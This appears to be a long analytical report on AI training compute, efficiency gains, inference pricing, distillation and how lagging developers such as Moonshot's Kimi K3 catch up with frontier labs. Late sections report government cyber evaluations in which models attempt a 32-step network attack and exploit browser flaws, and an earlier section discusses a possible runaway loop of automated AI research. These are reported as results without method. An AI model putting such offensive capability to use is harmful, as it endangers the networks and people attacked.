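Slower growth in the leader's training runs would help but would not reverse this. If the runs only doubled each year, they would still be four times larger after two years.

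A developer whose compute grows as fast as the leader's can stay around a year behind if software progress is tenfold, but doing so soon becomes expensive. The cost of frontier runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, so a developer that spends $9 million now, 1% of the cost of a $900 million run, would have to spend about $1.4 billion in four years to keep pace.

The table may be too favorable to the small developer. If the largest efficiency gains appear only in large runs, that developer's own methods improve more slowly than the leader's. The 60-fold rate also depends on having a better model to learn from, so the developer can use it to catch up with the leader but not to overtake the leader.

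### When cheaper training means more spending

Whether efficiency reduces a training budget depends on how much a better model is worth. A company that wants a model to sort its customers' emails only needs the sorting to be good enough. A tenfold efficiency gain cuts the cost of training that model by 90%, and the company has no reason to spend the savings on a smarter one.

An AI developer may be able to earn more with every improvement. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute brings in another $1 billion of revenue. The developer should increase its budget until an extra dollar of compute earns only one more dollar, which happens at

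$1 billion / ln 10 ≈ $430 million.

If each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth the same amount, more efficient methods produce a better model but leave the best training budget unchanged, because 10% more compute still means 10% more effective compute. Efficiency gains lower the best budget if each further tenfold increase is worth less than the one before, and raise it if each is worth more because a more capable model can take over longer and more valuable projects.

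Frontier developers have behaved as though better models are worth more to them than lower spending, since their training compute has grown about fivefold a year even as their methods improved. Competition also pushes them this way, because when every developer learns a better method, one that uses it to cut spending will fall behind those that use it to build a better model. GPT-5 was the main exception, but OpenAI reduced compute only for the final training run. A developer that stopped doing large runs altogether would also find it harder to tell which new methods work, since small tests can mislead.

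### AI that speeds up the research

AI now helps researchers find these improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much it helps at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

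METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI but called that figure uncertain. If compute kept growing at the same pace while overall improvement nearly doubled, the contribution from better methods must have more than doubled. In the *Rosetta Stone* estimate, better methods supplied 0.30 of the 0.55 points gained each year. From that starting point, their contribution would have had to grow about 2.7-fold, although Anthropic's starting point may have been different.

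Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight.

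The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes partly from models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold and made a single jump a less likely explanation.

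Progress had sped up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning training was a new method, so it could speed up progress even if AI systems did none of the research. But METR's comparison period includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival alone doesn't explain why progress sped up again after October 2025.

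AI systems do much worse when they have to do the research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The test covered one invention, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of research, but it fits METR's findings that Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

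Ryan Greenblatt argued, in response to Patel and Han's results, that improving data may be easier to automate because an AI system can choose a new mixture of text, train a small model on it, measure the result and try again. If better data caused most past progress, AI could speed up a large part of the work without inventing a new kind of model, though the tests would still need compute.

Some researchers expect full automation to start a feedback loop in which better AI finds better methods, which produce better AI. According to Ho, the loop would speed up by itself if doubling the total research effort more than doubled efficiency. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and they may be too high because gains attributed to researchers came from larger training runs. Ho leans against a runaway loop, but gives perhaps a 15% chance that automated research would make training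 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for new data would slow such a loop without stopping it. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results may also be hard.

A loop like that could eventually make large training runs less important. For now, AI assistance probably helps the leaders most, because competitors can't use the models that sped up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld the details partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

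## How running a model gets cheaper, and what that does to training

Inference, or running a model, requires chips whether the model is helping Anthropic's researchers, answering a customer, or attempting an RL task. The price of inference is falling very quickly, and that has changed which models developers train and how much compute they use to train them.

### What a token costs

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, explained the basic arithmetic in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. To write a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations for each active one. They also have to read the stored context, a set of numbers that the model worked out for every earlier token in the conversation and kept so that it wouldn't have to process them again. One pass through the model can write the next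 token for many users at once:

**reading time = (all parameters + users × stored context per user) / memory speed**

**arithmetic time = users × 2 × active parameters / chip speed**

Chips can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so a pass takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. Reading the parameters takes the same time for one user as for thousands, and Pope said that serving users one at a time could cost a thousand times as much per token as serving them together.

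Suppose a developer rents a rack of 72 chips at $2 per chip-hour, or 4 cents a second for the whole rack. The model's parameters fill half the memory, and the chips take 10 milliseconds to read them on each pass through the model. With one user, each pass produces one token, so a million tokens cost $400. With 2,000 users whose stored contexts fill the other half of the memory, each pass takes 20 milliseconds but produces 2,000 tokens. A million tokens then cost 40 cents, as long as the chips finish the arithmetic in that time.

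Handling many requests at once saves money but slows the response to each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second, 61 times as many as with five requests. But each user got only 32 tokens per second instead of 161, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. Some companies charge about six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed.

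Adding users to a batch does little to lower the cost per token once arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters. By Pope's rule of thumb, this happens at about 300 users times the ratio of total to active parameters. He estimated 2,000 to 3,000 users for a DeepSeek model. V4 Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it would need about 10,000. Pope told Patel that a batch of 2,000 users produces about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the traffic he remembered Google announcing for Gemini. A developer with too few customers to fill its batches pays more per token, even with an equally good model.

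Processing a prompt costs less than generating an answer because the chips can process all of the prompt's tokens in one pass. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Pope interprets fivefold gaps like this as a sign that chips generating an answer spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

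### Ways to lower the cost

**Lower precision** lets chips read the same model faster, since parameters in a 4-bit format take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones. The rounding that makes such formats risky in training does less harm when running a model.

**Drafting** uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would read a prompt, and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. It also supplies one token of its own. If the draft has four tokens and each has an 80% chance of passing, the average pass yields

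1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens.

With a suitable acceptance rule, the output is as good as if the large model had generated every token. Drafting works best when chips have unused arithmetic capacity. In a full batch, checking wrong guesses takes processing time from other users.

**A smaller stored context** matters most for long conversations, because every user's context is different and a bigger batch doesn't lower the cost of each one. In a model with 60 layers that each store 2,048 one-byte numbers per token, a conversation of 200,000 tokens would fill about 25 gigabytes. If all the layers shared one stored context, it would fill only 0.4 gigabytes. Pope named Character.AI as a company that shares context across layers. Another method, sparse attention, has the model read only part of its stored context for each new token, but reading too little makes the answers worse.

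AI agents make this part of the bill more important because they go back over the same files and messages at every step. Inc. Russia reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85% of agents' tokens are context that the model has already processed.

**Smaller models** have fewer parameters to read from memory and need less arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model also saves arithmetic, but it has more parameters to read than a dense model of the same quality. It is therefore much better value for a company with thousands of simultaneous users than for one with ten.

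**Better chips and software** also make running a model cheaper. Nvidia's Hopper systems linked eight chips at full speed, while its Blackwell racks link 72, which lets many more chips each read part of the same model at once. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that new software made some fast-response work up to five times faster in four months on the same chips. Nvidia also claims that its GB300 racks cut the cost per token by a factor of up to 35 compared with Hopper. That figure is for the most favourable case, and the saving is smaller for customers who can tolerate slow replies.

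### A 13-fold fall each year

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They counted the cost of a whole answer, so a model with a low price per token doesn't count as cheap if it needs far more tokens.

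One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%. The two figures agree if Epoch AI subtracted lucky guesses, because someone who knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would get 81.25% right.

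The price in the science example fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. The yearly fall also varied by subject, from 7- to 10-fold for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. An August 2026 post on CatalystNeuro's company blog, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, put the fall at about 30-fold over the previous year. As with software progress, training models for popular benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. One commenter on Epoch AI's article expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes failed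 attempts and the time a person spends checking the result.

### How much of the fall is technical

A price can fall because the model costs less to run or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, which would explain why prices fall fastest at the start. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying part of their customers' bills. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Competition probably contributed, since three companies are unlikely to have made the same technical advance at the same time.

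Better chips explain part of the fall, but how much depends on how one measures them. The yearly 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar counts only raw arithmetic, not improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. In another study for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li tried to include these improvements by estimating how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at once, each with a long stored context. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, this capacity grew 4.6-fold, while raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

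*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that the study assumed a workload with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request. On this workload, one GB300 chip can do the work of eight H200s, the last major chip of the Hopper generation. The Blackwell family supplied 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only half of its raw computing power.

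These numbers are estimates of what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI tested its predictions on Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted output. Another eightfold gain per chip is also unlikely soon, since Epoch AI expects a 2.2-fold gain from GB300 to Vera Rubin.

The two measures together allow a rough breakdown of the 13-fold fall. Inference capacity grew about 1.8 times as much as raw compute (4.6 / 2.6), and raw compute per dollar improved 1.49-fold, so chips may have cut the cost of inference by about 2.6-fold in a year. That leaves roughly fivefold for better models, better software and lower profits combined. The estimates cover different periods and different chips, so the fivefold figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, chips are unlikely to explain most of the fall, and price data alone can't distinguish the effect of better models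 from that of lower profits.

### Why heavy use favours smaller models

The cost of inference affects how a developer should train. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token and inference takes two, so leaving out RL,

**lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens served**

where N is the number of active parameters. A smaller N reduces both terms, but a smaller model needs more training data to reach the same loss. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to compare four models that would all reach the same loss. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

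| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Lifetime compute if it serves 5 trillion tokens | Lifetime compute if it serves 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 | 2.2 | 21.2 |
| 50 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.6 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| 25 billion | 44 trillion | 6.6 | 6.8 | 11.6 |

The 100-billion-parameter model takes the least compute to train. But a developer that expects to serve 100 trillion tokens should choose the 30-billion-parameter model, which takes three times as much compute to train but less than half as much over its lifetime. By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 15 billion parameters could never reach this loss, however much text it was trained on.

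For a fixed level of capability, the best training run is larger if the model will be used heavily, even though the finished model is small and cheap to run.

Pope estimated how far leading developers have taken this. He told Patel that total cost is often lowest when its parts are about equal, so a developer should spend similar amounts on pretraining, RL and inference. After roughly adjusting for chips' inefficiency at generating text, this means a model should train on about as many tokens as it will serve. Pope guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months before a newer one replaces it, which he rounded to 200 trillion tokens. Patel had heard a rumour of a model trained on 150 trillion. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives only 2 trillion, so developers may be using about 100 times the compute-optimal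 amount of data.

Every input to that estimate is a guess, as Pope said. His equal-spending rule roughly fits the table, where the best model for serving 100 trillion tokens uses 3.6 units of compute for training and 6 for inference. But that model is trained on only a fifth as many tokens as it serves.

The comparison with Chinchilla is a bigger problem, because the ratio of 20 comes from dense models. Nesov's ratio of 240 for a mixture of experts like V4 Pro would make 24 trillion tokens ideal for Pope's example, so 200 trillion would be about eight times that. Developers very probably do train well past the compute-optimal point, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, but "100 times" is the top of the plausible range.

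### Competition for chips

A chip serving customers can't train the next model at the same time. Pope thought a leading company might serve 500 million tokens per second across all its models. If those models averaged 100 billion active parameters, that would take 10²⁰ operations per second. He also guessed that chips generate text at about 30% of the efficiency they reach in training. If training runs at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, the company would need about 420,000 H100s to serve its customers, about twice the 200,000 assumed for the largest pretraining runs of 2026.

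The real number is probably lower, because much of the traffic goes to smaller models and a company may count repeated context in its token totals. But serving customers clearly takes chips on the same scale as a frontier training run. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Developers' own staff add to the demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

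Cheaper tokens relieve the shortage at first, since the same chips can serve more people. They also make new uses affordable, which can raise total spending. If the price falls 13-fold and customers use 20 times as many tokens, they spend 54% more than before. Token use on OpenRouter has grown on roughly this scale. Agents first used more tokens than people there in February 2026, and their use has since grown 14-fold, against 2.8-fold for people. Spending will have grown more slowly than token use, because most of the extra tokens are repeated context, which costs less to process. OpenRouter is also only one platform.

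Further progress may depend on tokens getting cheaper. Ord expects most future gains from reasoning models to require orders of magnitude more tokens per answer. Few customers would pay for that at today's prices.

Cheaper inference also directly lowers the cost of RL training. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If chips are only 30% as efficient at generating tokens as at training on them, the two operations take as much chip time as 6.7 training operations, so generation accounts for slightly more than half of the cost. Doubling the speed of generation would then cut the cost of RL by about a quarter, and a developer could do 36% more of it for the same money. The gain would be larger for a developer that discards many attempts without training on them.

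Revenue from customers helps pay for new chips, so competition with inference can slow the growth of training compute without shrinking it. Anthropic's yearly compute purchases are growing roughly sixfold each year, so even if training's share halved, the company would still add three times as much training compute as the year before. Competition with inference would hurt training much more if purchases slowed while customer demand kept rising, because selling an hour of chip time brings in money immediately, while a training run may not pay off for a year.

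### Large models that exist to make small ones

A developer can train a large model mainly to teach a smaller one through distillation, without ever selling the large one widely. Serving the smaller model can save enough chip time to make up for training the large one. Suppose the large model has 1 trillion active parameters and the small one has 100 billion. Serving 200 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the large model and 4 × 10²⁵ with the small one. At Pope's 30% efficiency, the difference would take as much chip time as 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, nearly as much as the largest pretraining runs of 2026 probably used. By this estimate, the savings from two months of heavy use could cover the large model's training.

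Training the small model directly on ordinary text would avoid the cost of the large one, but the table shows how quickly the need for data grows as a model shrinks. A large model can provide better training data than raw text. It can write worked solutions for software to check, and it can give a probability for each possible next token, whereas a web page shows only the one its author chose. SemiAnalysis claims in a section heading that distillation is better than RL for small models.

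Some small models have become very good. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. According to Xataka, Anthropic says its commercial model Opus 5.5 performs like the larger Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

Falling prices are poor evidence that developers can do without large training runs, because some of the cheapest models gained part of their ability by learning from expensive ones. If the large runs stopped, existing capabilities would probably keep getting cheaper for some years through better chips, software and training methods. But small models would no longer have stronger models to learn from, and developers would need another way to produce each new capability before they could make it cheaper.

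## How developers that are behind catch up

When a company trains a large model to teach its own smaller one, competitors can learn from the large model too. They can train their own models on its answers, work out how its developer built it, or hire people who built it. These routes help explain why developers with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute have usually stayed within a year of them.

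### Measuring the lag

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) draws this distinction and notes that people usually mean the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking lag is a forecast.

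The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal if both developers improve at the same steady pace. If each gains one point a month and the follower is six points behind, both lags are six months. If the leader then suddenly releases a model six points better than its last, the backward-looking lag stays at six months but the forward-looking lag doubles to twelve.

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag is the time since a closed model reached the same level, and Epoch's test for being level was fairly generous. To allow for noise, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When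 Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The scores also suggest a lag of more than four months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to a separate comparison by Epoch AI, which treated models within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest for GPT-4, which a Chinese model passed in May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons mostly cover the same companies. Much of the difference between their estimates of four and seven months probably comes from the method and the period.

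### Why the choice of tests matters

On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggests it is about two months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the lag at about eight months and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 on CAISI's tests.

CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them used questions that aren't public. V4 Pro did well on familiar kinds of exam, scoring 97% on competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. It did much worse on the two private tests, scoring 46% on abstract puzzles, against 79% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on rewriting software tools in another programming language, against 78%. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, so the private results are probably a better guide to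 how well a model handles new work.

In cybersecurity, the lag seems to have shrunk. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The table compares these results with two estimates by scaling01 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026.

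| Tests | Follower's model | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| DeepSeek's own selection | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| British government cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| ECI, unofficial estimate | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| US government tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

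The two figures for Kimi K3 differ even though they are from the same week. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are K3's strengths. The ECI covers more subjects and accounts for how hard each test is.

Some published gaps between models can't be converted into months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's finding that the best Chinese model was just 3% behind in September, based on LiveBench test scores of 81.1 for that model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. By the same scores, the Chinese model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's.

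In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. A lag of five to eight months best fits the broader tests of 2026. That may be an underestimate, because the leading American companies don't release all their best models and spend longer testing the ones they do release.

### Distillation

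In distillation as researchers first defined it, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. The student's training minimises

**distillation loss = −Σ teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)**

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a web page gives only one continuation, such as "Canberra". A teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 5% and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. But it could do so only because someone had already paid to train the teacher.

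Competitors usually can't see a closed model's full probabilities, so they send it large numbers of questions, keep the best answers and train their own model on them as ordinary text. People now call this distillation too. A developer can also get some of the benefit by using a stronger model to grade its own model's answers.

It doesn't take much data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek transferred the reasoning of its R1 model to smaller Qwen models with 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. One pass over these examples with the 32-billion-parameter model takes

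6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which would cost about $2,400 at the price Magic paid for compute.

That figure understates what distillation requires. The examples replaced most of the post-training, but the model still needed pretraining, which Alibaba had already done for Qwen. If Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for the 72-billion-parameter version, pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1's whole training.

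The smaller students also lost much more on some tests than on others.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
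| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as its teacher on MATH, but on the science test, where guessing would score 25%, its lead over guessing is slightly more than half the teacher's. Distilled models tend to be weak at recalling facts, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

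Distillation is also less useful for training agents that act in many different environments. A record of a stronger model's successful attempt shows the student one way to succeed, but the student may make a mistake the teacher never made and have no example of how to recover. Epoch AI expects developers that are behind to still need large-scale RL, and therefore the tasks and software for it.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a follower's compute several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities. The evidence is weak. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open-weight model that outperformed the best open-weight models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training.

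Data collected from another developer's model can be very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Even if all of these were output tokens, billed at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, they would cost $2 million. Anthropic spent billions of dollars on the research that produced its models.

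A developer that is behind still needs a stronger model to copy. Once its own model can do what the stronger one can, the developer has to find further improvements through its own research and RL. A leading developer can delay copying by limiting access to its best model, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected customers.

### Copying the method instead of the answers

A follower can also learn how the leader's model works. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that an approach works. If the leader tried ten expensive ideas and only one succeeded, a follower that learns which one can skip the other nine.

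Developers that are behind can catch up quickly, as the spread of reasoning models shows. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and several other developers had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method in about two weeks.

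AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example from outside language models. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. RoseTTAFold took roughly half the compute but was less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

These routes help close a gap less than they seem to, because the leaders use them too. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and any company with ten times its compute can adopt them. Researchers move both to and from the leaders, but the leaders can pay more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

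Copying also takes time. Even a follower that learned the leader's whole recipe on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Followers seldom learn the whole recipe. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for experiments, which suggests that they have to rediscover a lot.

### Can a follower overcome a tenfold compute gap?

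Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up for the shortfall. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but perhaps only by a factor of several. Copying other developers' methods helps both leaders and followers. Original research might even favour the leaders, since they can run more experiments. The Transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of compute.

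One counterargument is that a shortage of compute pushes small developers to take risks. A company with a huge training run has more to lose from an untested idea, so it may keep to familiar methods. DeepSeek did invent important ways to save compute. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough large enough to close the gap, but the best recent candidate, reasoning, came from OpenAI.

Since 2023, developers that were behind have caught up with one approach just as the leaders moved to the next. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, divides the period into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. It measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each era.

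In the first era, developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 on the study's combined scale in 2023, far below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, and open-weight models didn't close that gap until July 2024. OpenAI opened a new gap two months later with its first reasoning model. DeepSeek matched that model eight and a half months later, in May 2025. The third era began in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which worked reliably as an agent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it 4.8 months later.

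Cloutier's team concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only three eras, and the team chose where each one started. GPT-5.2 was stronger on the team's own agent benchmarks than the model they chose as a starting point, and open-weight models took six months to match it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the second era to the third.

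The measure also covers only the time a follower takes to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have usually released better ones. When DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, OpenAI had already released o3. The study therefore supports the claim that methods spread faster than they used to, but it doesn't show that followers are about to take the lead.

### Kimi K3

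Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence that a developer that is behind can nearly catch up. When Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its results with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, about twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The report attributes the model's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2, released a year earlier, to changes in design, training method and data.

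Neither the report's summary nor the launch announcement gives the training compute, but a rough estimate is possible. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, pretraining took

6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about as much compute as GPT-4's training used, seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2, and around a sixtieth of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP estimated for the largest runs of 2026. Training on 100 trillion tokens would raise it to only about a twentieth of the 2026 figure.

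Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a noticeable difference in user experience.

Independent results were just as uneven. The Decoder reported that people ranked K3 first for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5. But K3 solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90%.

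Training for public tests can't easily explain all of K3's good results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model came second to Fable 5 on a private set of office tasks that require searching through thousands of files. But it took nearly an hour per task and cost more than Opus 4.8.

The gap was widest in cybersecurity. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best models turned about half of the flaws into attacks that could run any program on the target, but K3 did not manage this with any of them.

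K3's unofficial ECI score was 155.5 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2), between the scores of OpenAI models from February and March 2026. thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that this is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, so K3 looks more like steady progress than a sudden leap.

The forward-looking lag was much longer. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an ECI score of about 161 in April 2026. The trend for Chinese models wouldn't reach that score until March 2027, 11 months later, with a range of nine to 14 months. This estimate is rougher than the backward-looking one because it involves converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale.

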